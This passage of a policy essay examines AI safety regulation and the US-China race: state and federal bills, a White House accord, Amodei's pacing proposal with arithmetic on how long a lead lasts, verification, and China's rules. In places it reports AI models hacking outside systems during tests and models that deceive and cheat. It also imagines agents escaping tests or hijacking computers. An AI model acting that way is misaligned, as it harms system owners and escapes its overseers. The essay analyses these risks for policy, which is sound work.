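### A federal bill with a wider hook

A bill in Congress is more explicit about its foreign reach. Written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, it would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that meets further conditions. A Chinese company that offers a model to Americans would probably fit that description.

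Those words might not extend the bill to training in China. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome the presumption that American statutes apply only domestically. A release to American users is easier to regulate because at least part of it happens in the United States.

A federal law would also address the complaint that companies face different rules in different states, but it would still be hard to enforce against a developer with no American assets. The bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it first.

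### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. All of them are American. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

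- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It applies only to companies that choose to sign, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Europe's Mistral have not signed.

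An accord like this can still reduce racing if each signatory is willing to be careful once it trusts the others to do the same. But it has no penalty to deter a company that profits by undercutting a careful rival. The auditors also report to each company's own board, so competitors may have to take the results on trust.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the six companies already followed several of the practices. The outside audit may be the most useful part, because it could begin well before Illinois requires one in 2028.

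The signatories disagree with the White House about what comes next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord leaves room for later laws, but until they pass, a signatory that thinks it is falling behind a Chinese rival can stop complying. The accord is therefore unlikely to make the United States lose its lead, but for the same reason it may fail when competition is fiercest.

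### The case against binding rules

The argument that binding rules would hand the race to China needs four premises:

1. Safety rules slow American developers down.
2. Chinese developers do not slow down to match.
3. The American lead is small enough for the delay to use it up.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm that the rules prevent.

Abiri collects many examples from 2025 of the argument. In January, after DeepSeek released R1, Sacks said Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. He wrote that the order had restricted American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style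 regulations".

Companies used the argument from China against state laws in particular. In March 2025 OpenAI told the federal government that state rules could weaken both American competitiveness and national security. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. Its supporters had warned that the country would lose to China without it.

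In December 2025 Trump then ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March 2026 the administration was urging Congress to override those laws. Crowell & Moring doubts that an executive order or a federal agency could override them without clear authority from Congress.

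American leaders were still making this argument in the autumn of 2026. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not take the lead on AI safety rules, and that losing the edge to China would threaten national security. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) relays both statements from American news reports. The article appeared in China's state-owned Global Times, which has its own reasons to criticise the statements.

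### What the state laws cost in money and time

The first premise is weak when applied to the current state laws, because none of them makes a company wait for permission to release a model. New York's original law would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed that ban. The law now mostly requires documentation and reporting. California's legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them disclosed enough.

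Latham & Watkins tells developers that compliance programmes built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, with no significant new spending for more than a year. Law firms sell compliance work, so they have little reason to understate how much is needed. The Illinois audit will probably cost more, since few auditors know enough about frontier safety. But it is a yearly check on compliance and need not delay any particular launch.

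Even a much larger bill would be small compared with the money the leading companies raise. Suppose compliance cost OpenAI $30 million a year, an invented figure. In September 2026 the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, at least a thousand times as much.

Delay matters more than money in a race. If American developers had a six-month lead, and rules delayed them by two weeks a year without delaying Chinese developers, the lead would last 13 years. If the rules delayed them by three months a year, it would last only two years. These figures are also invented, and they leave out the possibility that delaying one model also delays the successor it would have helped to build. But they show why a law that requires reports and a law that requires months of testing need separate arguments.

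OpenAI's conduct supports the same distinction. It warned against state rules in 2025 but endorsed the Illinois law in 2026, calling it one of the country's strongest on frontier AI safety. OpenAI may have concluded that the burden was small, or that three similar laws were better than fifty different ones. It may also have wanted to bind its competitors, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model would predict. None of these reasons fits well with a belief that the law would let China win the AI race.

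Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that good rules can speed up development, using evidence mostly from other industries. Financial companies that used a British regulator's "sandbox", a scheme for testing products under supervision, got authorisation 40% faster than by the usual route. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after Congress reformed the process.

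Both cases show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one. But American developers fear that a company without a regulator will be faster than a company with one, and neither case rules that out. Abiri's examples from environmental law are more relevant, because they include new products that rules encouraged, such as electric cars. But drivers wanted those cars for their own sake, and it is less obvious what profitable product would come from testing whether a model can help to make a weapon.

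Abiri also concedes that bad rules can be very expensive. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The state AI laws reduce the risk to small companies by reserving their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Whether developers would move away

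Companies have warned that regulation will drive them out, but such warnings are easy to make. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. The company stayed and later signed the code of practice. Abiri also cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. They were worried about finding talent and investment, and many founders who consider moving never do.

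Leaving California would not free a frontier developer from the state laws. If OpenAI moved its laboratory to Texas, it might have a better argument that California could not regulate its training. But New York and Illinois would still expect it to comply because it would deploy models to users there, and the same would be true if it moved to Singapore. To escape all three laws with some confidence, OpenAI would have to block users in California, New York and Illinois, which together hold about a fifth of the American population.

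Few large developers would give up so many customers to avoid writing reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both remain in San Francisco. If the state laws do shift activity abroad, they are more likely to do so by making American models slower or less attractive than by causing laboratories to move.

### Whether Chinese developers slow down

Chinese developers also face regulatory delays, contrary to what Sacks's complaint implies. China has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023, and Abiri reports that Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months. They often approved later models within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage.

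But the premise is only that Chinese developers won't slow down because American ones do, and the critics are probably right about that, even though China has its own rules. Beijing imposes its delay for its own reasons, and the delay does not get longer when Illinois adds an audit requirement. It also comes before a service reaches the public, so Baidu could keep training its next model while it waited.

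### What a short lead is worth

Abiri's main reply is that any lead is too short-lived to justify cutting safety work. He points out that at the end of 2023 the best American models were 17.5 percentage points ahead of the best Chinese ones on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A year later the gap was 0.3 points. On a mathematics test it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. Both gaps narrowed while the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and, in 2024, nearly twelve times as much private investment.

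He attributes the convergence to cheaper computing, openly published models, and researchers who take what they know with them when they change jobs. Export controls on chips did not prevent it, and he thinks they pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

The test scores probably exaggerate how much of the gap closed. When the best models approach full marks on a test, their scores bunch together even if one is much better at harder work. The figures are also about two years old.

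A more serious reply is that even a lead of a few months might be enough if the leader could use its models to speed up its own research, the goal Amodei described at Davos, and so pull further ahead. Abiri allows that sacrificing safety might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, but he thinks it would not. His evidence cannot settle this, because it comes from a period when AI did much less of the work of building AI.

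Some safety rules would help protect the American lead. California requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased model weights against theft, and Abiri himself mentions a 2023 breach in which someone stole details of OpenAI's technology. If better security stopped a rival from stealing a model that would have taken it six months to build, it could preserve far more of the lead than would be lost to the time spent on paperwork. Anyone who wants to stay ahead of China should support this requirement, even if they oppose the others.

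### Comparing the two dangers

Suppose that a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by r and raises the chance of losing the lead by q. If H is the harm from the catastrophe and L the harm from losing the lead, the rule is worth having when

r × H > q × L.

With invented values of 1% for r and 2% for q, the rule is worth having unless losing the lead would be more than half as bad as the catastrophe. People who fear Chinese dominance will set L very high. They can also argue that Chinese developers are less careful, so losing the lead would make a catastrophe more likely.

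For the existing state laws, q is probably close to zero, so even a small safety benefit would justify them. But r may be small too. California's law was already in force in 2026 when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Its definition of a reportable incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic damage, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer, so a break-in that hurt nobody might not have had to be reported.

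Those incidents suggest that stricter rules could prevent some harm. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A duty to act on such warnings might have helped, but it might also have delayed a model. The argument from China is therefore strongest against the rules that would most improve safety, and defenders of those rules cannot answer it by pointing out that the present ones place little burden on developers.

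Abiri also replies that racing makes everyone less secure, including the winner. He expects deregulation to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then to make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually to leave powerful AI systems under nobody's control. Xin Qiang of Fudan University similarly warns in the Global Times that a winner-takes-all approach would make it harder for the major powers to build common safeguards.

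Both are right that an American accident could harm Americans regardless of which country was ahead. But an American rule reduces only the risk from developers it can bind, and criminals can download Zhipu's models whatever the rule requires.

Abiri's title describes two countries that each drop their safeguards because they expect the other to do so. A critic could accept this and still oppose American rules, since a country that keeps its safeguards alone may end up worse off than if both dropped theirs. Abiri therefore needs to show that rules are worth having even if China never follows. He argues this well for rules that burden developers little and for rules that protect model weights. For a rule that would delay American developers by several months, his case depends on how much of their lead they can safely lose. Amodei wants a slowdown, but only to the extent that it preserves that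 lead.

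## Amodei's proposal to slow the frontier while keeping a lead over China

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that American AI companies slow down and use part of their lead over China to make their models safer. The lead is the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Domestic rules would slow companies under US jurisdiction, and controls on chip exports would hold back foreign developers. How much safer the models could become depends on how long the lead is and how quickly it would shrink.

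### The September plan

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing frontier AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because models increasingly help build their successors. The second is that OpenAI's models attacked outside systems during tests that summer. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

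Under what Amodei calls "pacing", companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers most need to study. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a lot from them. He argues that if a slowdown gave researchers even an extra year or two for this work before models became critically capable, it could greatly reduce the risk.

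The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Some of this is legally difficult, so they would need government support.
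3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In the two-firm example, embedded evaluators raise p, each firm's confidence that the other is testing thoroughly. But this works only if the rival lets them in, so Amodei wants governments to require them at every frontier company.

### Five principles for an American law

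*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) called transparency laws and chip controls insufficient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei outlined what he wants Congress to add. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, quotes much of the detail in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

| Principle | What a frontier developer would have to do |
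|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Submit its models to tests by a government agency or a licensed organisation |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators access much like an employee's |
| Speed limit | Wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones |
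| Pacing | Hold back a model that crosses a capability threshold until safety and security have improved to match |

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block public releases as well as internal training and use, the part of the race that a rule on sales misses. The proposal is also much stricter than the state laws, none of which makes a developer wait. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

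Anthropic has started to apply some of the proposal to itself. It is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026), and is trying out a 14-day waiting period. A Chinese developer would not have to do either.

### Chip controls alongside the safety rules

Amodei limits how far American companies should slow down. In his view, democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, *The Race to What?*, 2026). His reason, according to an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*AI"踩不踩刹车"，怎么都得扯上中国*, 2026), is that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States restrained itself in the belief that China would do the same, and China did not. He therefore wants strict verification in any agreement and, at least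 in the near term, a slowdown that protects the lead of the United States and its allies.

To protect that lead, Amodei asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wants it to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In November he backed the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which deal with chip controls.

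Anthropic had made this argument before. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Comments from Chinese executives give this some support. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of graphics cards its most severe problem.

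Both men would benefit from looser controls, but neither gains much from telling customers that his company is short of chips. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, even though the gap in test scores narrowed while they were in force.

### Estimates of the lead

The most quoted official estimate of the US lead over China is three to six months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave that figure in April 2026, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, but he did not explain how he reached it. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind, based on tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks.

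Epoch AI, a research group, uses a more explicit method, combining many tests into a single scale and measuring how long a Chinese model takes to match the best American model's score. In January 2026 it put the average delay since 2023 at seven months. For hacking alone, the House committee chairs' account of Zhipu's model implies about five months.

All these estimates depend on models that outsiders can test. American companies have powerful models they have not released, so the true lead could be longer. An average since 2023 may also be a poor guide to a year in which progress accelerated.

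The American lead in computing power is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine to one and argues that it matters more than a few months' lead in research. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its scenarios for 2028, where it calls the democracies' computing advantage substantial and warns against wasting it.

### How long a shrinking lead lasts

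Suppose that a developer at full speed makes one month of progress per month. The leader slows to a speed of a, the follower moves at b, and the lead is L months. The lead shrinks by b − a each month, so it lasts

L / (b − a) months.

If a developer with a 7-month lead slows to a speed of 0.8 while the follower stays at 1.0, the lead lasts 7 / 0.2 = 35 months. If the follower depends partly on the leader's work, it will slow down too. At a speed of 0.9, it needs 7 / 0.1 = 70 months to catch up.

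In the 35 months that its lead lasts, the leader makes progress that would have taken 28 months at full speed. Slowing down therefore gives it only 7 extra months for safety research, exactly the length of its lead. Slowing down more sharply does not increase this gain. At half speed, the lead would last 14 months and the gain would still be 7.

| Case | Leader's speed | Follower's speed | Lead lasts | Extra time gained |
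|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower keeps full speed | 0.8 | 1.0 | 35 months | 7 months |
| Follower depends on the leader | 0.8 | 0.9 | 70 months | 14 months |
| Follower speeds up | 0.8 | 1.1 | 23 months | 4.7 months |
| Theft cuts the lead to 2 months at the start | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10 months | 2 months |

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. With a lead of 7 months, the United States could gain at most 7 months before falling behind if China continued at full speed. To gain two years while running at 80% of full speed, it would need China to slow to about 86%. The plan therefore depends on slowing China down, through chip controls or an agreement. These calculations are for a lead that falls to zero, which Amodei does not want. If the United States kept 3 months of its lead, it could gain only 4 months with China at full speed.

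Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. If that means a 2% loss of speed, a 7-month lead would last 350 months, or about 29 years. Pacing at 0.8 would mean a 20% loss, ten times as large.

Lifland's group has modelled the waiting period that Amodei proposes. The group estimates that if American companies waited 60 to 90 days on every model improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about 2 months later than otherwise, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about 3.5 to 5 months later than otherwise. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. If China did not slow at all, the delay to white-collar automation would use up between half and about 70% of a 7-month lead, and all of a lead at the bottom of Bessent's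 range.

Anthropic's own steps would cause much less delay. According to the same model, delaying one training run by six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect. He expects the 14-day wait to cause a longer delay, about two to four weeks, if Anthropic keeps it up as progress accelerates.

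### Whether more computing power changes the sums

Parrack is more optimistic, partly because careless speed also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided such setbacks, it might not be much slower overall.

Parrack also argues that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes research only about 1.9 times as fast when both sides' models are equally capable, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The American laboratory could then cut its research speed by 40%, use the spare computing power for safety, and still move at 1.14 times the Chinese pace, so its lead would grow.

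Abiri's figures show Chinese developers nearly closing the gap in test scores despite a similar American advantage in computing. If that advantage were enough on its own to widen the lead, the lead should have grown steadily for years. Parrack would presumably reply that computing power matters more now that AI does much of the research. That is plausible, but it is a forecast, and a government that relied on it would need to watch closely whether the lead was growing.

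### What could break the calculation

Distillation could make the lead shrink faster or slower. According to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026), Anthropic said in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by distilling American models without permission. But a developer that learns mainly by copying has less to copy when the leader slows down, as in the 70-month case. It can catch up by copying, but it needs its own research to get ahead. Stopping distillation would protect the lead, but it might also push Chinese companies to do more of their own research.

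Theft of a model's weights is worse, because it can remove months of lead at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal it, and cites a 2024 RAND report to argue that the leading laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state. A slower pace would give the laboratories time to improve their security, but they would need to do so early, because a theft in the first month would leave too little lead to allow much of a slowdown.

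Some technology also gets past the chip controls. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested that vast quantities of the best American AI technology had got through. China can make more chips of its own, too, or use the ones it has more efficiently. CSIS reports Liang's view that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. If they closed that gap, they would speed up without importing more chips.

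A slowdown might also encourage China to spend more and combine its laboratories' computing power, since Beijing could see a chance to take first place. Parrack's figure of 3.5 compares one American laboratory with one Chinese laboratory, so the American advantage would shrink if Chinese companies pooled their chips and American ones did not.

The calculation also assumes that speeds stay constant, which they would not if AI sharply sped up its own development. Amodei's speed limit is meant for that moment, when going too fast is most dangerous and losing the lead could matter most.

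### A market leader asking for a slowdown

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning that competition. When Karpf wrote in September, Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to go public. It listed on Nasdaq on November 19, and eleven days later Amodei asked Congress to slow all its competitors. A slowdown that applied equally to every company would preserve the leader's position.

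The most advanced company would usually have to wait first, because the waiting period applies to models with significantly greater capabilities. Companies behind it could keep catching up. Anthropic would benefit more clearly from the parts of the plan aimed at China. Stan quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who points out in the Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models, and limits on chips and distillation would weaken those competitors.

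Karpf also asks whether the industry should police itself. The November principles partly address this by giving the government power to test and block models. His suspicion is a good reason to let a public agency set the limit on the pace of frontier development, but it does not show that having a limit is a bad idea.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, objects that OpenAI and Anthropic can slow down by themselves if they think their models are dangerous. The racing effect explains why they mostly do not, but Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals.

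### How dangerous a Chinese lead would be

Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. He expects Chinese projects to run risks of misalignment that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if the Chinese projects avoid those risks, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the case for keeping a lead more than he supports it. A country might have the best model for mathematics while its rival uses AI in more factories. A better model does not produce drones by itself, because someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the soldiers. Bauschard asks for a specific gap, such as the ability to launch cyberattacks that the other side cannot detect or recover from. He also sees a contradiction in warning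 that AI may escape human control while assuming it would obey the Chinese state.

This is a fair criticism, and the claim about American care is especially weak after the summer's break-ins. Amodei's best reply is that hacking is already a specific danger, and that AI that automates research could create large gaps in many fields at once. These are good reasons to fear a long Chinese lead, but much weaker reasons to fear a lead of two or three months.

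But Bauschard's objection does not undermine the case for slowing down. If a short Chinese lead would do limited harm, the United States can risk slowing by more than Amodei allows.

Bauschard also warns that an overwhelming American lead could provoke a conflict. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which suggested that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent. Slower American development might ease Beijing's fear of falling permanently behind, but chip controls designed to preserve the American lead would add to it.

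### Containment and cooperation at the same time

China rejected the plan within days. According to Stan, its commerce ministry called the September essay further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei accepts that cooperation with China will eventually be necessary but is openly trying to hold China back.

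Some critics outside China agree. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that export controls and rivalry have impeded an international framework for AI safety. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which describing an adversary negatively made the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats, but admits that it did not cover political leaders, who make the decisions.

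Controls might also make a deal more likely if the United States offered to loosen them in return for restraint. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a deal that binds both countries.

A threat of this kind works only if China can avoid the punishment by agreeing. Amodei wants to seek coordination "while also holding the line on export controls", so he offers China little in return for slowing down. Under his plan, China would have to accept both a slower pace and a lasting disadvantage. The plan would be easier to defend if he said when the controls would end.

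Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, believes Beijing could reconsider its refusal if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. But Washington is not committed to pacing either, since Trump opposed the idea the day after Amodei proposed it.

### The incident hotline

The two governments have been talking about narrower questions. At a May 2026 summit in Beijing, they discussed safeguards for the most powerful models and planned a protocol on best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting them. Bessent said China wanted to talk because of the American lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

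When Trump hosted a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and towards further cooperation. Amodei welcomed both in his November essay.

A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened. Reports of accidents could also give each side evidence that its own models might fail in the same way.

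A hotline is still far from a minimum safety standard that binds developers in both countries. Neither government learns from it how much testing the other's companies do. An American company that fears a less careful Chinese rival has as much reason to hurry as before.

### What a verified slowdown would need

On December 7, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support pausing frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. A week earlier, Amodei had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". The two statements are compatible if he thinks China is unlikely to agree to such a freeze.

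A pause needs much faster verification than a slowdown. Suppose the United States leads by 7 months and both countries agree to develop AI at 0.8 of full speed, but China secretly continues at full speed. The United States would lose 2.4 months of its lead in a year, so it would have time to notice. If both agreed to stop completely and China secretly continued at full speed, the lead would be gone in 7 months. Because China is already behind, it would fall further behind from the first day if the United States cheated, so it might need stronger guarantees than the United States does.

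Each side would have to know roughly how many advanced chips the other has and how it uses them. Satellites can find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) distinguishes methods that one country can use alone, such as intelligence gathering, from those that need the other's cooperation, such as inspections. Chips with tamper-resistant modules, like those proposed in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, could reduce the need for on-site inspectors if both countries trusted the modules.

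Amodei's waiting period would be especially hard for outsiders to check, because a company could use a new model for research without their noticing. Evaluators embedded in the company could notice. But Anthropic and other American companies now supply AI for national security work, so the US government would be very unlikely to give Chinese inspectors the access an employee has. China would presumably be just as reluctant to give American inspectors that access to its companies.

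Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends borrowing from arms control, where rivals found ways to check compliance despite distrusting each other. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body outside any single alliance with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Models are harder for inspectors to count than missiles, because a model is a file that someone can copy in minutes. The chips and power supplies needed to train models are easier to count, so an agreement would probably have to start with those.

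Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies have signed a statement calling for the tools needed to pace development deliberately. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Companies could try verification tools on one another first, since American developers also need proof that their rivals are slowing down.

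## China's own rules and what they require of its developers

A Chinese company usually cannot open a chatbot to the public at home until regulators have reviewed it. No American law requires such a review, although opponents of American safety rules often describe Chinese developers as free to do as they like. Nearly all of China's binding duties begin with the public launch, and most concern the content a service may produce. China requires developers to do much less to prevent a model from helping attackers or escaping its developer's control, which are the dangers that matter most in an AI race.

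### Registration and tests before a public launch

China's first rule of this kind took effect in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It covers recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in a feed. If a service can sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must register the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. In the registration, the provider describes what the algorithm does and assesses its risks. Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, extended registration to software that generates text, voices and images.

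The Interim Measures on generative AI services took effect on August 15, 2023. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) notes that the government revised them significantly after the first draft. The draft covered research and development, but the final text exempts companies and laboratories that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

Providers of AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register. In practice, local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China test a model before launch, and the national office makes the final decision. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. Providers must also use lawfully obtained training data, stop illegal output and retrain the model to prevent more of it, and explain their data and algorithms to inspectors on request.

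A 2024 document from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, describes what the assessment covers. It lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy and unreliable medical answers. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

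A model can therefore give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive or politically unwelcome text, because one such answer usually does little harm. It would be far too lax for help with a biological weapon, where a single useful answer could be enough to cause serious harm. None of the 31 risks concerns a model that evades human control.

China's labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect on September 1, 2025. Providers must put a visible label on generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden label identifying the provider in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when they find it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) enforces these rules with three other agencies. Labelling may make deepfakes easier to trace but does not make the underlying model safer.

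Fines under the 2022 rules are small, ranging from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (very roughly €1,200 to €13,000). The CAC's stronger power is to keep a service off the Chinese market, which for Baidu or Alibaba is the home market and the main source of revenue. In the earlier inequality, m is so large that the fine hardly matters, and Chinese developers comply.

### What the rules do not reach

One binding rule applies earlier, during research and development. *AI Safety in China #4*, by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that China's science ethics review, finalised in 2023, covers certain AI applications at this stage, including models that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at stake. The developer's own ethics committee reviews the project first, and outside experts then check it.

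The rule would probably cover a large chatbot model because of its influence on opinion, but it is less clear that the ability to write a cyberattack would bring a model under the rule. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists among recent translations a later draft regulation that would require ethics reviews for AI that could endanger people or sway public opinion. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Yan, 2026) reports that several Chinese cities were organising AI ethics reviews by August 2026. How much these reviews reduce racing depends on whether a company's own committee would stop its most important project.

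| Rule | Service for the Chinese public | Training and internal use | Weights published for foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration (2022) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Covered | Exempt until the developer offers a public service | Not covered |
| Labelling (2025) | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Science ethics review (2023) | Covered through the research behind it | Covered for some projects | Covered through the research behind them |
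| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |

The 2023 measures do not require a Chinese developer to get approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it posts model weights for users abroad. When the CAC approves a developer's chatbot for use in China, it approves the whole service, including the filters that screen questions and delete answers. A company in Milan that downloads the weights gets the model without those filters.

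China can also control what leaves the country through new AI export controls, introduced in October 2026, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged were "not the end of open weight". An export control can keep a model in China, but it doesn't require the developer to test it. If Beijing used the controls to protect a commercial or military advantage, a dangerous model of little strategic value might still leave the country.

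### Official warnings about loss of control

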